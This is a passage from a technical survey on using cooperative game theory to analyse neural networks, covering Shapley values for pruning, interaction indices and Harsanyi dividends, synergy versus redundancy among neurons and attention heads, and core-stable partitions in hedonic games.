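The method also failed to scale to AlexNet, a larger image classifier. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues had to estimate values one layer at a time, and removing the smallest weights worked slightly better. They suspect that their estimates were too noisy in such a large game. *Pruning Neural Networks Using Cooperative Game Theory* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2024), the short version of the work, omits this result and claims that the method surpasses standard ones.

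### Language models

More recent studies of language models mostly avoid the problem of size by choosing players larger than single neurons. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to Mixtral-8x7B, which has several alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. The players were its 256 experts, and evaluating 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 56 times as many neurons as Mixtral has experts. At the same speed per measurement, 1,000 orders would take about 500 days for that layer and more than 40 years for all 32 layers. A bandit method would reduce this time, but finding the top hundred neurons is a much smaller task than valuing all of them.

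*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole layers as players. A coalition's value is the inverse of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The paper estimates that an exact calculation would take 32 × 2³² evaluations (about 137 billion) even with 32 players, so it approximates the values with a sliding window.

Another way to save work is to ignore large coalitions. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates values for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT-base and TinyLlama using only single heads and pairs. The researchers recorded which token each head attended to most at each position in 500 arithmetic problems, and based the value function on how much these tokens varied rather than on ablation. A head can attend to many different tokens without helping the model answer, so its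 value doesn't necessarily measure its contribution to performance.

Some work keeps single neurons as players. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks neurons in networks that learn one task after another. It uses the same formula as Ghorbani and Zou to select neurons when capacity is limited. Continuous values can order the candidates for the last few places, which all-or-nothing labels can't do.

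### How much the axioms justify

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms. Kaufman and colleagues preferred it to standard machine learning methods partly for this reason, and Ghorbani and Zou defend the axioms as properties anyone would want in a measure of a neuron's contribution. The formula satisfies the axioms for any value function that gives the empty coalition zero. This holds even when two groups of neurons have lower accuracy together than the sum of their separate accuracies, which Stier and colleagues worried might prevent the axioms from applying to neural networks.

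Il Idrissi and colleagues make the more serious objection that the axioms govern only how we summarise the values of coalitions, so they can't show that the summary is useful for understanding a model. They would require only efficiency, because it ties the numbers to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. They write about a model's inputs, but this part of their argument applies equally to neurons.

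They describe two wider families of rules that keep efficiency. The Weber set allows any probability distribution over the orders in which players join, and the Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely. If A always returned before B and C before D, then B and C would get one point each and A and D nothing, for the same total of 2. There can be good reasons to favour some orders. Frye and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the orders should reflect known causal relations among the inputs, and an analyst could similarly restore a network's earlier layers first. The Harsanyi set starts from what each coalition adds beyond its smaller subgroups and allows any fixed way of dividing that amount among its members. The Shapley value divides it equally.

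Shapley values can mislead by giving credit to an input that the model ignores. In one example, a model adds two unrelated inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. The worth of a set of inputs is the share of the output's variance that they can predict. If the correlation is 0.9, the Shapley value of the ignored input is about 0.20, against 0.30 for the first input and 0.50 for the second. Proportional marginal effects, a different efficient rule, gives the ignored input zero and the other two 0.50 each. The problem arises from measuring worth by prediction. If we measure it by ablation instead, removing a neuron that the network ignores changes nothing in any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero.

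Additivity is a more awkward axiom for finding features. Suppose a neuron always raises the score by a point on French text and lowers it by a point on English text. By additivity, its Shapley value on an even mixture of the two is zero, the same as a dead neuron's, although it responds to an obvious feature.

The best defence of the Shapley value may be that it leaves the analyst less room to choose the answer. An analyst who picks the orders can give neuron A any credit between 0 and 1. Treating all orders alike builds in no preference, and neurons in the same layer have no natural order that would justify one. This makes the Shapley value a sensible default, but it doesn't predict which measure will work best. In the pruning experiments, the biased Banzhaf index did best with a single calculation, even though it isn't efficient, meaning that its values needn't add up to the network's score.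 Pruning doesn't require this, because it needs only the right ranking of neurons.

### From a ranking to features

Ghorbani and Zou examined their highest-ranked filters. Those in early layers responded to simple properties, such as vertical stripes or white rather than black, and those in later layers responded to properties such as how colourful or crowded an image was. Most of the top 100 were in early layers. A filter can rank highly because almost everything in later layers depends on it, so we can learn little from its rank about any particular thing that the network recognises.

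They got closer to finding features by changing how the game was defined. To find filters for zebras, they defined v as the share of zebra images the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. One of the most important remaining filters responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in the same photographs. The analyst has to name the class in advance, so this approach can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. The values also don't show whether the network needs both dumbbell filters or works with either one alone.

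In their work on experts, Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions alone can't reveal redundancy or interdependence. For example, if we rewire the four-neuron network so that v = AND(A,C) + OR(B,D), every neuron has a new partner, but all four Shapley values are still 0.5.

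## Measuring how neurons work together

To tell the original four-neuron network from the rewired one, we need numbers that attach to groups of neurons.

### Pairs and dividends

The pairwise interaction Δ(i, j | T) of neurons i and j, with a set T of other neurons intact, is what i adds to the score when j is intact minus what i adds when j is ablated. In v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D), neuron A adds a point only if B is intact, so A and B have an interaction of +1. Neuron C adds a point only if D is ablated, so C and D have an interaction of −1. What A or B adds doesn't depend on C or D, so the four pairs across the two groups have an interaction of 0. In the rewired network, A and C have the interaction of +1, and B and D have the interaction of −1.

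The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, extends this idea to coalitions of any size. It is what a coalition adds beyond everything its smaller subsets already provide. A single neuron's dividend is its value alone. A pair's dividend is its value minus the dividends of its two members, and a triple's is its value minus the dividends of its three members and its three pairs. Continuing in this way leads to the inclusion-exclusion formula:

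I(S) = Σ(T within S) (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For a triple, this is the value of all three neurons together, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single neurons.

In the four-neuron network, C and D have dividends of 1 each, the pair A and B has +1, and the pair C and D has −1. The other eleven coalitions have dividends of zero. A coalition's value is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, so the value of A, C and D together is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members, so A gets 0.5 from its pair with B, and C gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A and C therefore have the same Shapley value, even though their dividends differ.

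### Averaging over the other neurons

In this network, the interaction of a pair is the same whatever the other neurons are doing. In most networks it depends on T, and an analyst who wants one number per pair has to average. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, does this with the weights

|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

These are the weights of the ordinary Shapley value in a game where i and j have merged into one player. With four neurons, the weight is 1/3 when both other neurons are ablated, 1/3 when both are intact, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one is intact. The index is therefore +1 for the pair A and B, −1 for the pair C and D, and 0 for every other pair. A Banzhaf version gives every T the same weight and produces the same results here.

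A pair's index also equals a sum over every coalition that contains the pair, where each coalition contributes its dividend divided by one less than its size. The pair's score therefore includes a share of the dividend of every larger coalition that contains it.

### Which sign means synergy

A positive interaction means synergy, and a negative one means redundancy. The signs are easy to get backwards because the definition compares what neurons add, while most experiments measure what the network loses under ablation. The table shows both measurements for the four-neuron network, restoring neurons to the fully ablated network and ablating them from the full one.

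| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of gains from restoring each alone | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | +1 | −1 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of losses from ablating each alone | 2 | 0 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 |

A and B fit the usual description of synergy, a whole greater than the sum of its parts, only when we restore neurons. When we ablate them, removing the second adds no further loss. C and D show the reverse, because each can compensate when the other is missing. In general, the loss from ablating i and j together, minus the losses from ablating each alone, equals −Δ(i, j | all others intact). A joint loss greater than the sum of the separate losses is therefore a sign of redundancy. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this pattern.

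Some recent work interprets the sign the opposite way. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and zeroed its attention heads in pairs. For one pair, the losses from zeroing each head alone added up to 2.24, but the loss from zeroing both was only 0.73. The paper calls this pair the most strongly redundant and notes that the two heads are very similar. But if the heads could replace each other, zeroing either one alone would have caused a small loss, and zeroing both would have caused a large one. For at least one of these heads, zeroing it alone must have caused a loss of 1.12 or more, which is greater than the loss from zeroing both. With that head gone, the other made the output worse, so the two depend on each other even if they look alike.

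*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which examines medical language models, defines synergy as the effect of a joint ablation minus the sum of the separate effects, and interprets a negative result as redundancy. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect of ablating attention heads and certain MLP units was 1.8, or 24%, less than the sum. If these effects are losses, A and B produce the same kind of shortfall. The paper warns that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

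The two patterns can occur in the same task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated five induction heads (heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text), then the rest of the larger community of heads they belong to, then the whole community. In four models, the effects of the two partial ablations added up to well over the effect of the full ablation, so the model apparently needed both parts. But in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads destroyed less than 5% of the ability, because other heads compensated.

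### What pairs miss

Suppose v is 1 when neurons E, F and G are all intact and 0 otherwise. With G ablated, v is 0 whether or not E and F are intact, so the interaction between E and F is zero. The same is true of the other two pairs when their third neuron is ablated. An analyst who measured only pairs, with all other neurons ablated, would conclude that the three neurons don't interact, although the triple has a dividend of 1.

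Each pair's interaction is 1 with the third neuron intact and 0 with it ablated, so the Shapley interaction index averages the two cases and gives each pair 0.5. These scores show that the neurons interact, but not whether they do so in pairs or as a triple. A different network, in which each of the three pairs adds half a point by itself, has the same pair scores and a triple dividend of zero. The scores also shrink as groups grow. If ten neurons are all necessary for one point, each pair's Shapley interaction index is 1/9 and its Banzhaf version is 1/256, even though ablating any of the ten removes the whole point.

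Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make this problem into a theorem. Their model computes whether an odd number of three random bits are 1. When a bit is missing, they substitute a random one, which turns the answer into a coin flip. The expected output therefore stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known, and then moves by 1/2 in one direction or the other. Only the triple has a dividend, and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor, can report zero for every pair. (Shapley–Taylor does this only if the analyst also asks for triples. If pairs are the largest sets it covers, it divides the triple's dividend among them.)

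They conclude that a single signed number can't describe cooperation, and replace it with three numbers per player, based on how much the player adds in different contexts:

- its smallest gain in any context, which they call uniqueness
- its gain when added alone, minus that smallest gain, which they call redundancy
- its largest gain in any context, minus its gain alone, which they call synergy

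In the four-neuron network, A's smallest gain is 0, its gain alone is 0 and its largest gain is 1, so its profile is (0, 0, 1). For C, these gains are 0, 1 and 1, so its profile is (0, 1, 0). The profiles therefore distinguish two neurons with equal Shapley values. A's profile still doesn't identify its partner, so Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs. They separately record the largest positive and largest negative interactions over all contexts, so that synergy in one context doesn't cancel redundancy in another.

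The method was tested on ten attention heads that GPT-2 uses in the two-names task. Testing ten heads exhaustively takes 1,024 coalitions. The strongest synergy (0.38, with almost no redundancy) was between induction heads and the heads that suppress the repeated name. The strongest redundancy (0.23, with no synergy) was between an induction head and a head that detects repeated tokens. Both results fit the known circuit, in which the synergistic heads carry out successive steps and the redundant heads are two ways to detect the repetition. One head changed the score by only −0.02 by itself but had a synergy of 0.46, so testing heads one at a time would have missed it.

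The results were less clear for the heads that write the name. Their pairs scored higher on synergy (0.27) than on redundancy (0.17), although these heads might be expected to be interchangeable. Each pair's score is also the most extreme value across 256 contexts, so one unusual coalition can determine it.

### Coalitions as concepts

If a few coalitions have large dividends and the rest have almost none, those few may be the concepts the network uses. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed this idea in more than twenty papers. The players in this work are parts of the input, such as words or image patches. A positive dividend for the patches showing an eye, a nose and a mouth would mean that the three together raise the network's score for "face" beyond what they contribute singly and in pairs. An early paper, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse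 Concepts in DNNs* (2021), proves that the dividend is the only faithful measure of such a pattern's effect.

The dividends always reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. This is guaranteed for any function whatsoever, because there are as many dividends as masked inputs. The empirical claim is that most of them are close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that dividends are sparse under three conditions:

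1. No coalition above a certain size has a non-zero dividend.
2. On average, the output rises as more of the input is visible.
3. The output doesn't fall too quickly as parts are masked. The average with m′ visible parts must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible parts, for some constant p.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words from each sentence as players. They counted a dividend as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible coalitions had salient dividends. The constant p was between roughly 0.9 and 1.5. At p = 1.5, showing a model half the words must raise its output by at least 35% as much as showing it all of them.

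The proof explains only part of this result. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences violated the second condition, yet their dividends were also fairly sparse, with averages of 43 to 80 salient coalitions. The theoretical upper bound was about 180 to 290, around six times the number observed. The first condition had little effect in this test because its size limit of nine excluded only the coalition of all ten words.

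Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails. If the output depends on whether the number of visible parts is odd or even, every coalition matters. Random noise in the output spreads to all the dividends and is worst for large coalitions. Redundancy can also prevent sparsity. If any one of ten parts is enough to earn a point, each of the 1,023 non-empty coalitions has a dividend of +1 or −1, even though the rule is simple.

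The group addresses this by allowing OR interactions alongside AND interactions, so that ten interchangeable parts need only one term. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that divides the output for every masked input into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the division that makes the final list of interactions as sparse as possible. The method also learns to remove small amounts of noise. Selecting the explanation because it is short weakens the sparsity claim. A function with no structure still couldn't be reduced to fifty terms this way, so the models must have some regularity. But whether a given interaction appears as an AND or an OR depends partly on the procedure.

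Even if the list of salient coalitions is sparse, those coalitions may not be concepts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found about 20 to 80 salient coalitions per input, but notes that no theory guarantees that any of them represents something meaningful. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) also notes that its definition of a concept may not match human concepts. As support for the definition, it cites evidence that the same interactions often recur in other examples of the same category and in other networks. Recurrence makes a coalition less likely to be an accident of one input, but two networks could also share a pattern that no human would recognise as a concept.

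Scale is another limit. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) notes that real prompts have too many words to test exhaustively, so researchers have to pick a few words to test and leave the others in place.

These results don't automatically apply to neurons. A dividend among words describes what the model responds to, not which neurons produce the response. The third condition also looks doubtful for neurons, because it requires performance to decline gradually. When filters were removed from Inception-v3 in random order, the network was apparently useless for most of each sequence, which suggests a far steeper decline.

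### Neurons built to be dividends

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed *HarsanyiNet*, a network in which each hidden neuron computes the dividend of one set of inputs. A neuron's activation may depend only on the inputs in its set, and it must be zero if any of them is masked.

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of a few neurons in earlier layers, sets it to zero if any of those neurons is inactive, and applies a ReLU. Training determines which earlier neurons are used. Each neuron is assigned the union of the input sets of those earlier neurons, so later neurons can represent larger sets. The network's output is a weighted sum of all these neurons' activations. The dividend of a set of inputs is the sum of the weighted activations of the neurons assigned to that set.

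Chen and colleagues built the network to calculate Shapley values quickly. One run produces the activations, and dividing each weighted activation equally among the inputs in its set gives the exact values, apart from errors of around one part in ten million. Sampling methods needed thousands of runs to get reasonably close. The network correctly classified 99.2% of handwritten digits and 89.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, well ahead of two earlier designs with the same purpose.

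HarsanyiNet shows that a neuron can represent one coalition of inputs, but the neuron does so because the architecture forces it to. An ordinary neuron is often polysemantic and usually stays partly active when one of its inputs is missing. HarsanyiNet's players are still the inputs, and each coalition belongs to a neuron, whereas research that looks for features in groups of neurons treats the neurons as the players.

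### Interactions among a thousand players

*SPEX* (2025) extends the search for interactions from about 20 players to about 1,000. It works with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. The coefficient of a coalition T is

F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) × Σ(S) (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

where S ranges over all coalitions. For a pair, this is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction, so F is 0.25 for A and B and −0.25 for C and D. If only a few coefficients are large, methods from signal processing can find them without testing every coalition. *SPEX* reports reconstructing language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score players singly, but it may still need about 20,000 runs for 100 players.

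Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large coefficients tend to form hierarchies. When a coalition had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the coalitions made by dropping one of its members. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the method runs the model on random coalitions, trains a set of trees to predict the results, and computes the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the results as accurately as the trees did.

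Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a model, using the attention heads in three consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the players. The value v of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history with the other heads in those layers zeroed. They repeated this for early, middle and late layers. When they used the results to choose which heads to remove, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned by a purely additive method or by the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads therefore contain useful information that scores for single heads leave out.

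Interactions within a layer made up a larger share of the total in later layers. This could reflect how the heads work together, or it could just result from using accuracy as the payoff. Heads that only add to the same logit can still interact when the payoff isn't the logit itself.

The method can also miss interactions that lack a hierarchy. Whether a network's interactions are hierarchical or sparse depends partly on the mathematical description used. The three-neuron AND has only one non-zero dividend, but it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, which form a perfect hierarchy. A network that scores when an odd number of three neurons are intact has seven non-zero dividends but only one non-zero Fourier coefficient besides the constant term, so decision trees have no smaller interactions to build on.

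At the sampling rates Butler and colleagues used, a layer of 14,336 neurons would require 400,000 to 1.6 million runs. That is far fewer than the number of coalitions, but no one has shown that the method works on a layer anywhere near this large.

### Synergy in information theory

Information theory has its own measure of synergy: the information that variables give about a target only when observed together. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent random bits and the target Y is 1 when they differ. Either bit alone gives no information about Y, but together they determine it, so they have one bit of synergy. If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y, they have one bit of redundancy instead.

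If we define the value of a set of variables as the information it gives about a target Y, the pairwise interaction equals synergy minus redundancy. A pair with one bit of each therefore has an interaction of zero, the same as a pair with neither. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents this ambiguity as the reason for partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. This method divides the information that two variables give about a target into redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each variable. Standard information theory provides only three equations for these four unknowns, so the results depend on how we define one of them, usually redundancy.

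Informational synergy can be measured without ablation, and it can differ from game-theoretic synergy. Suppose neurons A and B each have a constant activation across all inputs, and the network needs both. Constant activations carry no information, so their informational synergy is zero, but zeroing either neuron still lowers the score by one point. Two neurons may also jointly predict the answer even though the network never uses their activations.

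The two vocabularies are also easy to confuse when researchers use information measures in a cooperative game. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* defines the dividend of two attention heads as their mutual information, which can't be negative, and treats the high positive dividends in BERT's first layer as evidence of redundancy. In a game based on ablation, positive dividends for pairs would mean synergy.

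Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of informational synergy in language models, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families generate 100-token answers to various prompts, and recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token. (For the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads.) They then calculated how much information each pair of heads carried jointly from one token to the next, and how much it carried in duplicate. Finally, they ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant by each head's average over all its pairs.

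Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to a quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics test most when those heads were the most synergistic, less when they were chosen at random, and least when they were the most redundant.

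*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes these experiments to show that the synergistic heads are causally necessary for tasks that require integration. The experiments do show that these heads matter, but synergy may not be the reason. The ranking closely follows depth, and the heads used for comparison were chosen at random from the whole model, so heads in the middle layers might be more important regardless of their synergy.

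The result for redundant heads is hard to interpret. If those heads were backups for one another, like C and D, disrupting them all at once should have hurt the model's performance substantially. Either enough copies of their information remained elsewhere, or heads with redundant information cannot replace one another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a head's output is a poor guide to its content, and they did not study MLP neurons.

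## Which groups hold together: the core and hedonic games

Interaction scores show which neurons work together, but they don't divide a layer into groups. Twenty neurons have 190 pair scores, and a single neuron may score well with members of several possible groups. Game theorists settle such cases by working out which groups would stay together if any set of players could leave and form its own coalition.

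### Dividing a shared payoff

Suppose that a coalition's value is like a sum of money that its members can divide as they wish. A payoff division gives each player i an amount p(i), and these amounts add up to v(N), the value of all the players together. The core is the set of payoff divisions that give every coalition at least what it could earn by itself:

Σ(i in S) p(i) ≥ v(S), for every coalition S

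If a coalition received less than v(S), its members could leave, divide v(S) among themselves and all be better off.

When a network scores one point only if neurons A and B are both intact, every division of that point between A and B is in the core. The four-neuron network v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D) has an empty core. It still scores 2 without D, so A, B and C must together receive all 2 points, which leaves nothing for D. But D alone scores 1, which is more than it would receive in the full group.

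Redundancy causes the problem here. Acharya and de Raaij give a condition that rules it out. If no player's marginal contribution falls as the coalition grows, the core is not empty and contains the Shapley value. Neuron C does not meet this condition because it contributes 1 by itself and nothing once D is present.

The core can be empty even when merging two coalitions never loses value. In another of Acharya and de Raaij's examples, three parties have one vote each, and any two of them can pass a bill worth 1. Some party must receive a positive amount, so the other two together receive less than 1 and would do better without it.

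For games like these, the least core contains the divisions that minimise ε, the largest shortfall of any coalition. In the four-neuron network, D must get at least 1 − ε, and A, B and C together must get at least 2 − ε. These add up to 3 − 2ε, but only 2 is available, so ε must be at least 0.5. Giving C and D 0.5 each and splitting the remaining point between A and B in any way achieves this minimum. The Shapley value, 0.5 for everyone, is one such division.

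Like the Shapley value, a division in the core gives each neuron one number. It assumes that all the neurons have joined a single coalition, so we can't use it to split a layer into groups.

### The partition with the highest total

A more direct approach is to look for the partition whose coalitions have the highest total value, a problem known as coalition structure generation. There are even more partitions than coalitions. Six players have 203 partitions, and twenty players have about 52 trillion partitions but only about a million coalitions.

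If merging coalitions never loses value, the coalition of everyone is already a best partition, so there is no need to search for one. In the four-neuron network, merging C and D loses value, and the best partition is {A,B}, {C} and {D}, with a total of 3. This is more than the network can ever score, which is 2, because the total counts the second part of the task twice, once for C and once for D, each measured with all other neurons ablated. The partition into {A,B} and {C,D}, which matches how we built the network, totals 2, the same as the coalition of everyone.

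An analyst can avoid this double counting by scoring pairs and defining a coalition's value as the sum of the scores between its members. The coalition of everyone is again best if no score is negative. If the pair A and B scores +1, the pair C and D scores −1 and every other pair scores 0, the highest total for a partition is 1. Because the other scores are 0, every partition that keeps A with B and separates C from D reaches this total, including {A,B,C} and {D}, so the highest total doesn't determine a single grouping. A partition with the highest total may also be unstable.

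### Hedonic games

In many situations, there is no payoff to divide. For example, a student who joins a project group may care only about who else is in it. Drèze and Greenberg introduced this idea in 1980, and it led to what are now called hedonic games.

Each player i in a hedonic game ranks all the coalitions that contain i. An outcome is a partition π of the players into coalitions, and π(i) is the coalition that contains i. A coalition S blocks π if every member i of S strictly prefers S to π(i). A partition is core-stable if no coalition blocks it. In 2002, Bogomolnaia and Jackson compared core stability with conditions that consider only moves by single players.

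For neurons, the rankings usually come from a formula u_i(S) that scores coalition S for neuron i, and a neuron "prefers" the coalition with the higher score.

Some hedonic games have no core-stable partition. Three players are enough:

| Player | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1} | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {2,3} | {1,2} | {2} | {1,2,3} |
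| 3 | {1,3} | {2,3} | {3} | {1,2,3} |

If all three players are together, any one of them would rather be alone. If all three are alone, any two would rather form a pair. If 1 and 2 are together, player 2 would rather be with player 3, who is alone and willing. Similarly, if 2 and 3 are together, player 3 would leave to join player 1, and if 1 and 3 are together, player 1 would leave to join player 2. These are the only five partitions, so none of them is stable.

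### Sums and favourites

A full ranking is impractical to write down, since each of twenty players belongs to 524,288 coalitions. The simplest shortcut is to give each player a value for every other player and add them up:

u_i(S) = Σ(j in S, j ≠ i) w_i(j)

Here w_i(j) is the value that player i places on player j. Games of this form are called additively separable, and specifying one with twenty players takes only 380 numbers. For neurons, w_i(j) could be the interaction score of i and j.

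Additively separable games can also have an empty core. *Learning Hedonic Games* (Sliwinski and Zick, 2017) gives an example with five players in a ring. Each values the next player clockwise at 2, the previous one at 1, and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more has a member with a negative total, who would rather be alone. That leaves only neighbouring pairs and single players, and since five is odd, at least one player is alone. The neighbour who values that player at 2 gets at most 1, so both would gain by forming a pair.

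Alcalde and Revilla described a class of preferences in 2004 that always has a core-stable partition. It uses the player's choice set ch(i,S), which is the subset of S, including i itself, that player i likes best. Preferences are top-responsive if they satisfy three conditions:

- Every coalition has exactly one choice set for each of its members.
- If i prefers ch(i,S) to ch(i,T), then i prefers S to T.
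- If ch(i,S) and ch(i,T) are the same and S is a smaller part of T, then i prefers S.

In 2007, Dimitrov and Sung proved that these games also have partitions that are stable in a stricter sense, in which no coalition can make one of its members better off without making another member worse off.

Additively separable preferences need not be top-responsive, because a bad partner can outweigh a good one in a sum, whereas under top-responsive preferences extra members never outweigh a better choice set (a player's best subset of a coalition). Suppose neuron 1 values neuron 2 at +3, neuron 3 at +1 and neuron 4 at −5. Its choice set in {1,2,4} is {1,2}, worth 3, and its choice set in {1,3} is {1,3}, worth 1. Top-responsive preferences would therefore rank {1,2,4} above {1,3}. But the sums are −2 and 1, so neuron 1 prefers {1,3}.

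Preferences can belong to both classes. In *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*, Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) discuss games in which each player regards every other player as a friend or an enemy. Players want as many friends as possible in their group and, among groups with equally many friends, as few enemies as possible. An additive formula can express these preferences if one friend counts for more than all possible enemies put together.

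### The top-cover algorithm

Alcalde and Revilla also showed how to find a stable partition when preferences are top-responsive. Their top-cover algorithm works like this:

1. Each remaining player names the other members of its choice set among the players who remain.
2. For each player, collect everyone we can reach by following these names from one player to the next.
3. Make the smallest of these collections a coalition and remove its members.
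4. Repeat until nobody remains.

In an example with six neurons, each has one favourite among the other five. A neuron prefers any coalition with its favourite to any without. If two coalitions both include the favourite, or both lack it, the neuron prefers the smaller one. One way to produce this ranking is to score each coalition by adding 6 for the favourite and subtracting 1 for every other partner.

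| Neuron | Names | Players reached, including itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1,2} |
| 2 | 1 | {1,2} |
| 3 | 1 | {1,2,3} |
| 4 | 5 | {4,5,6} |
| 5 | 6 | {4,5,6} |
| 6 | 4 | {4,5,6} |

The smallest collection is {1,2}, so neurons 1 and 2 form the first coalition. Neuron 3's favourite is no longer available, so it does best alone and {3} comes next. The favourites of the remaining neurons still form a cycle, so these neurons form the last coalition, {4,5,6}.

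Neuron 3 would be better off with neuron 1, but neurons 1 and 2 are already in the coalition they rank highest. Neuron 4 would prefer {4,5} to {4,5,6}, because the smaller coalition still includes its top-ranked partner. But neuron 5 would be worse off in {4,5}, because it would lose its own top-ranked partner, neuron 6.

The general proof extends this argument. Suppose a coalition blocks the result, and let X be the earliest-formed group that shares a member with it. In X, that member already has its choice set from everyone who was available when X formed. The blocking coalition can only be better for that member if it contains the same choice set but leaves out someone else in X. The members of the choice set must gain too, so the coalition must also contain their choice sets, and so on along the chain. Because X was the smallest collection, the chain from any member reaches all of X.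 The blocking coalition must therefore include everyone in X, so it is no improvement.

The circle of three depends on asymmetric scores. Pairwise interactions are symmetric, so neuron 4's score with neuron 5 is also neuron 5's score with neuron 4. With symmetric scores, 4 names 5 only if the score of 4 and 5 is higher than that of 4 and 6. Likewise, 5 names 6 only if the score of 5 and 6 is higher than that of 4 and 5, and 6 names 4 only if the score of 4 and 6 is higher than that of 5 and 6. These three conditions cannot all hold. If each neuron names only its best partner and there are no ties, symmetric scores can produce only pairs and single neurons. Larger groups need asymmetric scores or several favourites per neuron.

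### Why smaller coalitions have to count as better

Stability means very little without the preference for smaller coalitions. If a player's utility never falls when new members join, every player rates the coalition of everyone at least as highly as any other, so nobody can strictly gain by leaving. The coalition of everyone is therefore core-stable, whatever the scores.

More partitions of the six-neuron game are stable if coalition size doesn't affect a neuron's payoff. In this version, a neuron gets 1 if its favourite is in its coalition and 0 otherwise. A neuron that already has its favourite can't gain anything, so only neurons without theirs can form a blocking coalition. Such a coalition exists only if 1 and 2 are apart, or if 4, 5 and 6 are all in different coalitions. Of the 203 partitions, 35 are stable, including the coalition of everyone. When smaller coalitions count as better,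 only the partition found by top-cover is stable.

The same difficulty arises when hedonic games are applied to language models. Chowdhury and colleagues define a coalition's value to a neuron as the sum of the neuron's scores with its best partners there, up to k of them. They present the resulting preferences as top-responsive, but the formula doesn't penalize extra members. Adding a neuron to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value to its existing members, so putting the whole layer in one coalition is stable. If no scores tie, a deduction for each member would restore the missing condition, as long as it was too small to outweigh any difference between the scores.

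### Learning a stable partition from samples

The top-cover algorithm requires every player's choice set, which in general depends on a vast number of coalitions. Sliwinski and Zick asked whether a limited sample of coalitions could be enough. They adapted probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard way of stating what an algorithm can guarantee when given only some of the cases.

Let D be a probability distribution over coalitions. The algorithm receives m coalitions drawn independently from D, together with the value that each member places on its coalition. It then proposes a partition π, which is PAC-stable if

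Pr(S blocks π) < ε, for a coalition S drawn from D

The samples may be unrepresentative, so the algorithm has to succeed only with probability at least 1 − δ. It may also report that the core is empty. It has to work for any distribution, without knowing which one produced the samples. The number of samples m may grow only polynomially with the number of players n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

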